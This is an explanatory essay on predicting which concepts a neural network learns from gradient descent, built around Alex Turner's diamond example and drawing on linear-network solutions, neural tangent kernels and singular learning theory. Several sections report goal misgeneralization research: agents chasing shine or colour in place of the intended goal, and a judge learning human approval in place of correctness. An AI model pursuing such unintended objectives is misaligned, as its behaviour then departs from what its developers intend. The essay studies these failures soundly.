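# Predicting Which Concepts a Neural Network Learns from the Dynamics of Gradient Descent, and Whether a Theory Can Arrive in Time

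## What a predictive theory of learned concepts would have to say

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The weights start out random, and a training procedure changes all of them slightly, many times over, until the network's outputs fit a body of data. Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, learn to write prose, translate and program this way, and their developers find out what else they learned mostly by testing them afterwards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training is so complex that developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviours a model will exhibit. With a predictive theory of learned concepts, they could predict more of this behaviour, because they would know before training what a network will represent internally and which of those representations will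 influence what it does.

Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), sketched such a theory in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). If a network of a certain architecture and size were trained on a certain kind of corpus, he wrote, we could use the theory to predict that "it will contain a diamond concept with high probability". If the network were then fine-tuned, or trained further on a particular task, we could predict that it would "hook up its primary decision-influences to the diamond-abstraction". Turner thought this "quite possible to understand given enough time", but he doubted that there would be enough time before somebody needed the answer.

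Turner makes the remark as a concession in an imagined dialogue. He spends most of the essay arguing against a rival plan to build a grading procedure that no AI system can fool, and his opponent in the dialogue replies that attempts to "just understand SGD" have a record of failure too. Turner grants that the precise theory is not coming soon but argues for analysing the learning process anyway, and he sets himself a deadline of about a year for results.

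Alignment writing often uses diamonds as an example because one can ask whether an AI system cares about diamonds without first settling what humans value. The example also helps distinguish a concept from a decision-influence, since a language model may represent diamonds in great detail and never act for the sake of one. A concept here is a property that a network represents internally, so that an observer can read it from the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input) and changing the representation changes the output. A decision-influence, which Turner also calls a value or a shard, is a learned computation that makes some actions more likely in some contexts. His example is a student who values doing well at school. In a range of situations, something in the student's head adds weight to plans that lead to learning and good grades.

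The word "primary" also matters because Turner expects trained systems to have many values by default, each active in some contexts but not others. A theory that only listed those values would leave out which ones take priority.

### The update rule, and loss as a chisel

The inputs to such a theory are all known. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. The learning rule, in its simplest version, is one line:

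new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

or, in symbols, θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)). The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little and the others stayed put. If the slope for some weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. Written this way the rule needs the loss on the entire dataset at every step, which is too expensive in practice, so engineers estimate the gradient from a small random sample each time. That is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, a name that here also covers close relatives such as Adam.

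Simon and colleagues are optimistic because a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient, so nothing about the process is hidden. They see complexity as the obstacle. The four ingredients interact in nonlinear, high-dimensional ways, and no one has yet found a simple description of real data.

Turner draws a different conclusion from the same equation. The loss enters the equation only through its gradient at the current weights on the current sample, and nothing in the rule makes the loss a goal for the network. He therefore compares the loss to a chisel, which shapes a statue one cut at a time but need not look like it. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it treats for lifting its front paws, even though the trainer cares about lifted paws only as a step toward standing.

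GPT-3 was trained only to reduce its error at predicting text. Turner quotes his collaborator Quintin Pope, who points out that a user can easily prompt GPT-3 to pick out difficult examples for its own future training, which is a way of raising its error. A drive to keep prediction error low therefore does not seem a good description of what GPT-3 learned.

The writer gwern disputes Turner's general claim, arguing that reward, the counterpart of loss in training by trial and error, really is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* relays this argument. Turner's claim looks weakest for systems built to choose actions by searching for the highest predicted reward, since those aim at reward by design. Turner also allows that the simpler picture, in which training just produces whatever scores well, is good enough for chess,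 where the win condition is clearly defined. The dispute doesn't need to be settled here, because both sides need an account of how a series of updates produces particular internal structures. Turner calls our ignorance of that mapping the bottleneck of the whole alignment problem.

### Why low loss does not settle what was learned

Suppose every training room contains exactly one diamond, which is also the shiniest object in the room. The rules "go to the diamond" and "go to the shiniest object" then earn the same score throughout training. They lead to different objects only when something else in the room is shinier than the diamond, such as a bright sapphire next to a dull diamond.

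A small example shows what SGD does when two features always occur together in training. An agent scores each object and walks to the one with the highest score. The score is a weight w_d if the object is a diamond, plus a weight w_s if it is the shiniest thing in the room. During training both terms are present or both are absent, so the loss depends only on the sum w_d + w_s. The gradients for the two weights are therefore equal on every sample at every step. SGD adds the same amount to each weight, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If w_d starts at 0.02 and w_s at 0.05, and training adds 2 to both, a dull diamond scores 2.02 and a sapphire that is the shiniest thing in the room scores 2.05, so the agent walks to the sapphire. If the starting values were swapped, it would walk to the diamond, although the loss would be the same throughout training.

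If the shine signal instead reaches the network three times as strongly, the shiniest object contributes 3 × w_s, and the slope for w_s is three times the slope for w_d. Starting from near zero, training that adds 0.4 to w_d adds 1.2 to w_s. The training diamond scores 0.4 + 3.6 = 4, much as before, but the dull diamond now scores 0.4 against 3.6 for the sapphire, and no ordinary starting value would reverse that. The signal's strength and the learning rule together make the outcome predictable. Researchers use the term inductive bias for a tendency like this one, towards one solution among several that fit the data equally well, and a predictive theory is in large part a theory of such biases.

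*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this problem. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. Training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the unintended objective once conditions change. Even with perfect labels, a system trained to judge whether code is correct may learn to predict either correctness or what the human engineer would say, because both are optimal on the training data. The result shows that an agent can learn the unintended objective, but finding out how often this happens requires looking at trained agents.

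Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding occasions when the red line was in the way, it went to the gem 89% of the time, in 102 trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same question with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and over 10 million test episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one particular colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Changing only the seed, the random number behind a run's chance elements, and retraining could alter the preference. Both halves of the toy calculation therefore have real counterparts. A theory that predicted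 a preference for colour over shape would have matched the first result, but it would have missed what the agents had learned, which was neither "yellow" nor "line" but a feature nobody had thought to include among the candidates.

More varied training data can break the tie between concepts that fit the original data equally well, but the amount needed differs from case to case. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right and ignore coins put elsewhere. Moving the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was at first always in the top right corner, Langosco and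 colleagues had to enlarge the region of possible positions a good deal before their agent stopped relying on the corner. A theory ought to predict whether a little variation will be enough in a given case.

The list of lookalikes is longer for real diamonds. In the exchange *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a critic expects that trying to instil a diamond goal would produce subgoals about glittering things, stones cut in stylised ways, and being near diamonds rather than there being diamonds. Turner asks why "rather than" and not "in addition to", a fair question since he expects many values to form anyway. But he agrees that getting the diamond shard to form properly is hard, and names this as a primary way his own story could fail. He thinks fairly simple interventions would plausibly fix it, but that prediction is untested.

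### How to tell whether a concept is there

A forecast that a network will contain a diamond concept is worth little unless someone can check it afterwards. Researchers have three main instruments.

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that takes a network's activations as input and learns to predict a label such as "there is a diamond in this picture". If it succeeds on new pictures, the information is somewhere in the activations. But if every diamond in those pictures is also the shiniest object, the probe will succeed even on a network that represents only shine. To rule this out, the experimenter must think of shine and include pictures where the shiniest object is not a diamond. Success also doesn't show that the network uses the information. A linear probe can fail even when the information is present, because it finds only what lies along a direction in the space of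 activations. Simon and colleagues list the idea that features take this form among the often implicit assumptions of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The researcher then names each item by looking at the inputs on which it is active. This can reveal concepts nobody was looking for, but each name is a human judgement from a limited set of examples. An item that seems to represent "diamond" may also respond to cut glass that was not among them. One concept may be scattered over several items, or the autoencoder may miss it altogether because it sits in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The method also assumes that any one feature matters on only a small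 fraction of inputs.

Causal interventions directly test whether the network uses the supposed diamond direction. The experimenter deletes the direction from the activations, strengthens it, or copies in activations from a different input, then checks whether the behaviour changes. If the agent stops walking to diamonds once the direction is gone, that is much better evidence of use than any probe can give. However, editing may put the network in a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about normal operation. Another part of the network can also take over the deleted function, making an important component seem unimportant. And if the direction represents both diamond and shine, removing it disrupts both.

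Under the earlier definition, a concept must be readable and must affect the output, so a probe alone cannot establish one. Simon and colleagues describe reverse-engineering trained networks as still largely qualitative and reliant on human judgement. A forecaster's claim about a diamond concept is therefore testable only if the test inputs, the instrument and the threshold for success are fixed beforehand.

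### Four grades of prediction

Results that people describe as "predicting what a network learns" differ greatly in what they predict. We can sort them into four grades, described here using the diamond case.

1. An aggregate: the network's loss on fresh data will be about so much.
2. The order in which known skills appear: it will tell stones from other objects before it tells diamonds from glass.
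3. The presence of a named concept: it will contain a representation of diamonds.
4. The role of that concept in decisions on new inputs: faced with a dull diamond and a bright sapphire, it will go to the diamond.

Turner's sentence contains a grade 3 claim followed by a grade 4 claim. Success at grade 1 does not guarantee success at either of these grades. For example, the two toy agents with swapped starting weights have the same loss throughout training but walk to different stones.

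The theory that Simon and colleagues see emerging is mainly meant to describe "coarse aggregate statistics" of learning, which is grade 1, and they expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Part of the difficulty is that "diamond" is a human concept. Predicting it from first principles would require expressing what a diamond is in terms of the training data, and they say that meaningful functions of this sort are hard to describe mathematically. They hope that theory and interpretability will meet in the middle.

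A grade 2 prediction can correctly give when a model will learn a skill without giving where in the network the skill will develop. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows a very small language model, Pythia-14M, as it learns to tell which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. Its progress over training was remarkably stable across seeds, but the layer containing the key attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, varied markedly. A change of seed would therefore have invalidated a forecast of the skill's location but not of its timing.

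Grade 3 requires different networks to learn the same concepts, because otherwise there is nothing general to predict. Simon and colleagues review a good deal of evidence that separately trained networks form similar representations, more so as they get larger and better, but add that nobody fully knows how far this extends and that the apparent agreement depends heavily on how similarity is measured. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of language models that differed only in seed. The models came to agree quickly and reliably on frequent words and on function words such as "the", and less so on rare words and content words. This suggests that models trained from different seeds agree least on the kind of word Turner chose, since "diamond" is a content word and not an especially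 common one. However, the comparison concerns outputs, so it is only indirect evidence about internal concepts, and the larger models came back into agreement faster late in training.

At grade 4, the intuitive forecast that an agent will value what it was trained on can be wrong even for simple objects. In the experiments of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some features drove generalisation more strongly than others, and training an agent on one feature could lead it to value a different feature more or less than usual. A grade 4 theory would have to predict all of these cross-effects for an architecture nobody has trained yet.

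The theory would also have to specify how certain its predictions are. When the outcome depends on the seed, as it sometimes did for colour and shape, a theory that ignores the seed can predict only what proportion of networks trained this way will go to the diamond. Turner's "with high probability" already allows for that. But a developer usually trains a very large model once, and a figure of 60% is not much help to someone about to do so.

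## Mathematical theory: networks whose learning can be solved

For a few simplified kinds of network, theorists can use a formula to calculate, from the data and the starting weights, what the network will have learned at any point in training, without training it. Turner had much larger networks in mind, but these calculations are forecasts in his sense because they use only information that exists before training starts.

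The best-understood example is the deep linear network, an ordinary neural network without the nonlinear steps between its layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Several such layers can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, so these networks have little practical use. But they learn differently from a single layer because their output depends on products of weights, which is enough to make learning happen in stages.

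### The two-layer linear network

In the smallest version, the input is the number 1. It passes through a weight a and then a weight b, so the output is ab, and training should bring that output to a target σ. With the loss ½(σ − ab)² and very small steps, the update rule moves the weights at the rates

da/dt = b(σ − ab) and db/dt = a(σ − ab).

Write s for the product ab, the strength with which the network has learned the pattern. By the product rule, ds/dt = (a² + b²)(σ − s). If the two weights start out equal, or "balanced", they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2s and

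ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

Growth is slow while s is tiny, because the rate is proportional to s itself. It then speeds up, and it stops as s approaches σ. From a starting strength s₀ the solution is an S-shaped curve:

s(t) = σe^(2σt) / (e^(2σt) − 1 + σ/s₀).

Setting s to σ/2 gives the time at which the network has half learned the pattern:

t = ln(σ/s₀ − 1) / (2σ).

With s₀ = 0.001, a pattern with σ = 4 reaches half strength at ln(3999)/8, or about 1.04 time units. A pattern with σ = 1 reaches it at ln(999)/2, or about 3.45. At time 2, the network has learned the strong pattern almost completely and the weak one to about 5% of its full strength. In a single-layer network, the equation is ds/dt = σ − s, and both patterns reach half strength at about 0.69, so depth causes the network to learn the patterns in stages.

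*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) showed that, under the right assumptions, the equations for how a full network with many inputs and outputs learns split into independent copies of this one. There is one copy for each pattern found by singular value decomposition, which separates the table of correlations between inputs and target outputs into patterns that each link a group of inputs to a group of outputs. The strength of a pattern, called its singular value, is the σ in that pattern's equation.

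### Animals and plants before birds and fish

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applied this to how categories form. Its network receives an item's identity and learns to output the item's properties. In a small version of the paper's example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals.

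This table is small enough to decompose by hand. It contains a pattern common to all four items, with strength √7, or about 2.65. The contrast between animals and plants has strength √3, or about 1.73, and the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have strength 1. These strengths come from the table alone, so the formula can predict the half-learning times before training. With s₀ = 0.001 again, the times are 1.49 for the common pattern, 2.15 for the contrast between animals and plants, and 3.45 for the two finer contrasts.

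The formula also predicts temporary mistakes. While the network has learned the animal pattern but not yet the difference between canary and salmon, it partly applies the canary's ability to fly to the salmon. In this example, the output for "salmon can fly" rises to about 0.38 and then falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues prove that a single-layer network never makes such mistakes, which they compare to young children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

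The order of learning is a grade 2 prediction. The solution also describes the middle layer, where the two animals end up on one side of an axis and the two plants on the other. It therefore predicts that the network will contain an animal–plant distinction, which is a grade 3 prediction in this tiny world. The solution fixes the arrangement only up to a rotation, so the random seed still determines which neurons carry the distinction.

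Saxe and colleagues also asked when a network learns a category at all. Suppose a dataset has N_o objects and N_f features, and hidden in it is a category of K_o objects that tend to share K_f features. A shared feature occurs in a member with probability p, and features occur elsewhere with a lower probability q. Whether the network learns the category depends on a single number, its coherence:

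C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f).

The network learns a category only if C is greater than 1, and it learns the category better the higher C is. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 objects sharing 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 objects sharing 30 features has a coherence of 0.71, so the network cannot distinguish it from noise.

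This threshold comes closer than any other result in this section to the first half of Turner's sentence, because it gives the conditions under which a concept will be present. However, it applies only to a table whose columns are already meaningful properties. A corpus of text or photographs has no column for "is a diamond", and a linear network could not build one out of pixels. The order of learning has somewhat wider support. In earlier simulations that Saxe and colleagues compared with their solution, a nonlinear network trained on animals and plants also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items.

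### What the solution assumes

The neat split into separate patterns requires very small learning steps, small and balanced starting weights that already line up with the patterns, and "whitened" inputs, which are uncorrelated and equally strong.

The alignment assumption is the easiest to defend. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) proved in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* that small random weights align by themselves, as long as one pattern is clearly the strongest. If the weights start at size ε, then when they reach ordinary size along the strongest pattern, everything else is of order ε^(1 − σ₂/σ₁), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the strengths of the strongest and second-strongest patterns. For ε = 0.001 and strengths of 4 and 1, that is about 0.006. For strengths of 1 and 0.9, it is about 0.5, so the two patterns grow together rather than in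 distinct stages.

When strengths are close, the starting values can also reverse the order. A pattern with σ = 1.1 that starts at 0.001 reaches half strength at time 3.18, but one with σ = 1 that starts at 0.005 reaches it at 2.65. A forecast of which skill comes first is therefore safe only when the two skills' strengths in the data differ by a good margin. If the random starting weights are large, the stages tend to disappear. In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Braun, Dominé and colleagues found exact solutions for networks that have already learned something, as in fine-tuning, but only for linear networks.

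The whitening assumption matters most for the diamond problem, where the signals for "diamond" and "shiniest" are perfectly correlated in training. The assumption therefore excludes the case in which we want to know what the network learned.

The tie is simple enough to solve without whitening. The earlier calculation gave each signal a single weight. If each signal instead passes through two balanced weights in a row, the strength of each feature grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so SGD preserves the ratio between the two strengths rather than their difference. With the same starting strengths of 0.02 and 0.05 and the same final total of 4.07, the two-layer agent ends with about 1.16 for diamond and 2.91 for shine, compared with 2.02 and 2.05 in the one-layer agent. If both strengths start at 0.02 and the shine signal is three times as strong, shine supplies about 98% of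 a final score of 4, compared with 90% in the one-layer agent.

This is a grade 4 prediction because it specifies which stone the agent will walk to when the two features no longer appear on the same stone. The calculation also shows depth turning a small random difference in the starting weights into a strong preference. But it works only because someone built the two candidate features into the model by hand. The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained settled on a colour channel that nobody had listed as a candidate.

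### Lazy and rich training

Training changed how much weight the two-stone agent gave each feature, but it could not create new features. Very large networks can also learn this way, and theorists can then solve their learning dynamics even when the networks are nonlinear.

Consider a single training step on an example x′. It changes the output at another input x by roughly the learning rate, times the error on x′, times

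K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) is the list of slopes of the output with respect to every weight. K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a correction on one input carries over to another. If the weights hardly move during training, K keeps its starting value, and with a squared-error loss and small steps the whole process reduces to a form of linear regression. Theorists can work out K from the architecture. With a description of the input data they can then accurately predict the network's average error on new examples for any target function, as Simon and colleagues recount. That is a grade 1 prediction, and one that really is available before training.

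But the network learns no features. Its internal activations stay close to their random starting values, and training only finds a useful weighting of the features present at the start. Researchers call this the "lazy" regime, as opposed to the "rich" regime, in which internal features change. A lazy network could use a diamond feature only if its random starting weights happened to supply one. Lazy theory also tends to overestimate how many examples a real network needs, because real networks can build features suited to the task.

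Multiplying a network's output by a constant can move it from one regime to the other. If the output is α times a weight, raising the output by 1 takes a weight change of 1/α, which is about 0.03 for α = 30 and 10 for α = 0.1. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network of three. With α = 30 the loss fell while the weights barely moved, but with α = 0.1 the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three units. The scale of the final layer has the same effect as a network's width, its number of neurons per layer, goes to infinity. If the final layer is scaled by one over the square root of the width, the features stay fixed, but if it is scaled by one over the width, the weights have to move further to compensate and the network learns features.

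Lazy training produces a smooth exponential decline in the loss, but Zhang and colleagues found linear networks whose loss falls just as smoothly while they learn the solution characteristic of rich training. The loss curve alone therefore can't reliably identify the regime. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) studied the weights of small networks fitting a sine curve, splitting the recorded weight changes into a few main directions and adding up their effects on the output. When the calculation held each direction's effect at its initial value, the reconstruction got steadily worse as training went on, as expected outside the lazy regime. The neural tangent kernel still predicted the fitted curve well, so a theory can apparently predict a network's outputs on a simple task while being wrong about how the network produced them.

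Lazy theory may suit the second half of Turner's forecast better than the first. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models are fine-tuned in a nearly linear regime. If so, a researcher could measure a pretrained model's kernel and estimate how training on one kind of example would change the model's behaviour on another. This method would require a model that has already been pretrained, and would take its existing concepts as given.

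### Carrying settings from small models to large

The lazy–rich distinction has had one clear practical use, which is helping engineers choose training settings, such as the learning rate, for very large models. Finding good settings by trial and error is too expensive at that size, and settings that work for a narrow network often fail for a wide one.

Theorists therefore write the learning rate as η = η₀ × width^c and ask which exponent c keeps training stable as the width grows. They do the same for the scale of the initial weights. In very wide networks, if training neither diverges nor stalls, the features either stay fixed or change as the network learns. The scaling that lets them change is called maximal update parameterization, or μP. With μP, engineers can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a production-size one. Simon and colleagues show this for transformers,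 the architecture behind today's language models, trained on a small text corpus. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the usual scaling, but stayed nearly constant under μP.

The theory does not fully explain this success. Its proofs concern infinite width, but transfer in practice depends on how quickly the best settings stabilise as width increases. How to scale depth is less settled. Transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under the two sensible ways of scaling a network to great depth, and it is not yet clear which is more important to study.

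μP doesn't belong to any of the four grades, because it forecasts good settings and nothing about what the network learns. Still, anyone who hopes to use small models as a guide to the concepts in a large one needs both to train in the same regime. Otherwise the small model might build features while the large one left its own nearly frozen, and the comparison would be useless.

### Features that have to wait for other features

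To study rich training in nonlinear networks, theorists invent tasks whose hidden structure they know. In a single-index model, the input x is a long list of random numbers, and the answer depends only on one weighted sum of them: y = g(u · x). The network must learn both the direction u and the function g. A multi-index model has a handful of such directions. On these tasks, a rich network's first-layer weights grow along the relevant directions, and theorists have proved that it needs fewer examples than any method with a fixed kernel. Predicting that a network will learn to represent u · x counts as grade 3, although this feature has no meaning beyond the formula.

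Sparse parity is a harder test. The input is a string of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess with two of the three bits right predicts the label no better than chance. Barak, Edelman and colleagues, in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), trained 15 kinds of network on smaller versions, with up to 30 bits and k from 2 to 4. For every kind of network and every version, there was a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the trials succeeded. The number of steps needed grew roughly as n to a power that depends on k, which is close to the best that any method of this general type can do. The error stayed near chance for most of the run, then dropped suddenly.

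Barak and colleagues give good reasons to think that SGD is not searching blindly until it gets lucky, although it looks that way. Blind search would sometimes succeed very early, but over a million trials of one set-up, none did. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and hardly at all on which random examples came up, which is not what blind search would produce. They showed that the gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits from the start and that SGD keeps amplifying the difference. A suitable measurement of the weights reveals this progress, but the loss does not. They also found that the power of n gets worse on larger problems, so extrapolating from small cases would have been too optimistic even here.

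The rest of the task can make a feature much easier to learn. When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, it has no correlation with any single bit or pair of bits. To first approximation, the gradient on a unit's weight for x₃ is proportional to the product of its weights for x₁ and x₂, which both start out tiny. When the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, x₁ correlates with the answer by itself, so its weight grows at once. The gradient on the weight for x₂ is proportional to the weight for x₁, so the weight for x₂ grows next, and then the weight for x₃ grows for the same reason. Theorists call such a target a staircase. A target's leap, a measure that Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz studied in 2023, is the largest number of new bits that the network must learn at once. The staircase has a leap of 1, and x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3.

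A concept's frequency in the corpus is therefore not enough to predict how soon the network will learn it. That timing, a grade 2 matter, can also depend on whether the data reward simpler features from which the network can build the concept. Parity tasks also leave out the main difficulty of the diamond problem, which is to predict which of several equally good features the network will choose. In a parity task only one set of bits fits the data, so the theory only has to predict when the network will find it.

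### Why the loss stalls and then drops

The loss often stays flat for a long time, falls quickly, and then stays flat again. Parities are an extreme case of this pattern. Zhang and colleagues explain such plateaus by saddle points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction but the network has not reached a minimum, like the top of a mountain pass. Training becomes very slow near these points.

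Wide networks contain saddles that come from narrower networks. Adding a second unit to the best possible network with one hidden unit leaves the outputs unchanged if the new unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The gradient for the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weights, and vice versa, so both gradients are zero and gradient descent leaves the new unit's weights at zero. The wide network can therefore spend a long time near this saddle, where it acts like a one-unit network. When it escapes, it often follows a path on which it acts like a two-unit network, until it reaches the next saddle. A "unit" here is a neuron, a filter in an image network, or an attention head, and Zhang and colleagues measure the simplicity of a solution by the number of units it needs.

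They find two reasons why units come into use one at a time. In linear networks, the cause is the data, since stronger patterns grow faster. In networks where the output depends on the square of a unit's incoming weights, such as a simplified form of attention, the cause is the starting values. The simplest such equation is dv/dt = v². A unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99, when a unit that started at 0.008 has reached only 0.04. Under exponential growth, the second unit would have been at 0.8 when the first reached 1. A small difference in starting values therefore determines which attention head learns a skill. This may partly explain why, in the Pythia-14M runs described earlier, the timing of a skill was stable across seeds but the location of its attention heads was not. However, those models are full transformers, and the theory covers only much simpler ones.

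The account predicts that adding attention heads shortens the plateaus, because it narrows the gaps between starting values, but that adding neurons to a linear network makes little difference. It also predicts that making all the data's patterns equally strong removes every plateau after the first from a linear network but only shortens those of the attention model. Simulations confirmed all of these predictions.

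The theory also has limits. Networks with a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity called tanh begin in the expected way but probably do not move from saddle to saddle afterward. Networks with large random starting weights generally don't move from saddle to saddle either. The analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks, and for deeper ones Zhang and colleagues offer simulations and a conjecture. These are grade 2 predictions in which the "skills" are counts of units. We could know that a network will pass from one unit to two and still not know whether it will separate stones from other objects before it separates diamonds from glass.

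### A formula for the first layer

The neural feature ansatz approaches features from the other end. It is a regularity that researchers found by measuring trained networks, and theory has so far explained it only in part. If W₁ is the table of first-layer weights and ∇ₓf(x) lists how sensitive the output is to each part of the input x, then after training

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average over the data of ∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ.

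The left side records which directions in the input the first layer amplifies, and the right side records which directions the output depends on. Suppose a trained network computes f = 3x₁ + x₂. Its sensitivities to x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 1 everywhere, so the right side is a two-by-two table with entries 9, 3, 3 and 1. The formula predicts that the first layer amplifies the combination 3x₁ + x₂ and ignores the perpendicular direction. Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic and inexact, but report that it often predicts the most strongly amplified directions very accurately. Similar rules hold in deeper layers.

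Both sides of the formula describe the trained network, so the result falls short of grade 3, although it sounds like it qualifies. An agent would satisfy the formula whether it had learned to follow diamonds or shine. Using the formula to predict what a network will learn requires knowing beforehand what its output will be sensitive to, which is most of what Turner wanted the theory to provide.

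### How far the theory reaches

For realistic networks, the most reliable forecasts are still of the total loss. Within a family of architectures, loss falls as a power of the computation, the amount of data and the number of weights. If the exponent for computation is 0.1, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by about 0.79, and if it is 0.05, by about 0.89. That difference is worth a lot of money to someone planning a large run. Developers estimate the exponent by training smaller models and fitting a curve. Theorists have proposed several sources for the power laws, including the effective dimension of the data and a spread of common and rare subtasks, and the architecture and optimizer may also matter. But as of April 2026, according to Simon and colleagues, no framework could robustly predict the exponents beforehand across realistic settings. So even at grade 1, successful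 forecasts for large models are extrapolated from smaller ones rather than derived from theory.

Simon and colleagues nevertheless see the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics, and their technical case for it is stronger than the record on exponents suggests. One of their better examples is the curvature of the loss. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers train networks on the full dataset at every step, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and stays near it, and recent theory closely matches the path of the weights. They argue from cases like this that a theory can be exact about totals and averages without tracking individual weights, just as the gas laws give the pressure of a gas without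 tracking individual molecules.

The analogy also shows why success of this kind may not help much in predicting whether an agent will prefer diamonds, because the curvature would settle near 2/η whichever stone it preferred. This is why Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics is too low-level to settle questions of meaning alone. Two of the open problems they list bear directly on grade 3. The first is that nobody has a formal definition of a "feature" that could be used to prove that a network will contain one. The second is that there is no unified solvable model of networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights, as all practical networks are. Linear networks, kernels, parities and index models each cover part of the problem, and a theorist has to choose one before knowing whether it resembles the network in question.

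A third open problem is that every calculation above assumes data simpler than any real corpus: a table of properties, random bits, or numbers drawn from a bell curve. Simon and colleagues point out that networks often seem to learn from a small set of statistics of their data, and they ask which statistics those are. For a deep linear network on whitened inputs, they are the correlations between inputs and outputs, which is why a few lines of algebra could show when the network would learn to tell the canary from the salmon.

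## Mathematical theory: predicting representations from the structure of the data

Solving a network's learning process means tracing its weights from their starting values to the end of training, which nobody can do for a large transformer. Theorists can instead study which final weights are most likely given the data, without working out how training reaches them. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students have developed over more than two decades, does this for an idealised learner that follows Bayes' rule.

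A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of choosing one. The initial probabilities are called the prior. After n examples, the learner multiplies each prior probability by e^(−nL), where L is that setting's average loss per example, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The loss must be the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which is what language models minimise. The rescaled probabilities are called the posterior, and predicting what the learner will learn means predicting where the posterior will concentrate.

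### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Take a family of neighbouring settings, the best of which has loss L. Any setting whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n has almost no posterior probability left. The family's total therefore depends on L and on the volume of settings within about 1/n of it. As the permitted margin ε shrinks, that volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. With a margin of 1/n the volume is about n^(−λ), so the family's total is about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of that total is the free energy:

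F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

The family with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures a solution's effective complexity. If the data determine all d of a network's weights, λ is d/2. Each free direction, in which the weights can move without changing the loss, lowers λ by ½. In the two-stone agent from earlier, the loss depends only on the sum of the diamond weight and the shine weight, so one of the two directions is free and λ is ½ instead of 1. Textbook statistics assumes that there are no free directions, but neural networks have many, which makes them "singular" models that need a separate theory.

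### When a complex solution displaces a simple one

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and solution B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50. B is more accurate but much more complex. After 10,000 examples, A's free energy is 1,000 + 5 × 9.21, or about 1,046, and B's is 900 + 50 × 9.21, or about 1,361, so the learner prefers A. After 100,000 examples, the figures are about 10,058 and 9,576, so it prefers B. The two free energies are equal when 0.01n = 45 ln n, at about 48,600 examples.

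The change is abrupt because the posterior odds are e raised to the difference in free energy. They favour A by nearly 9,000 to 1 a thousand examples before the crossing, and B by about as much a thousand examples after it.

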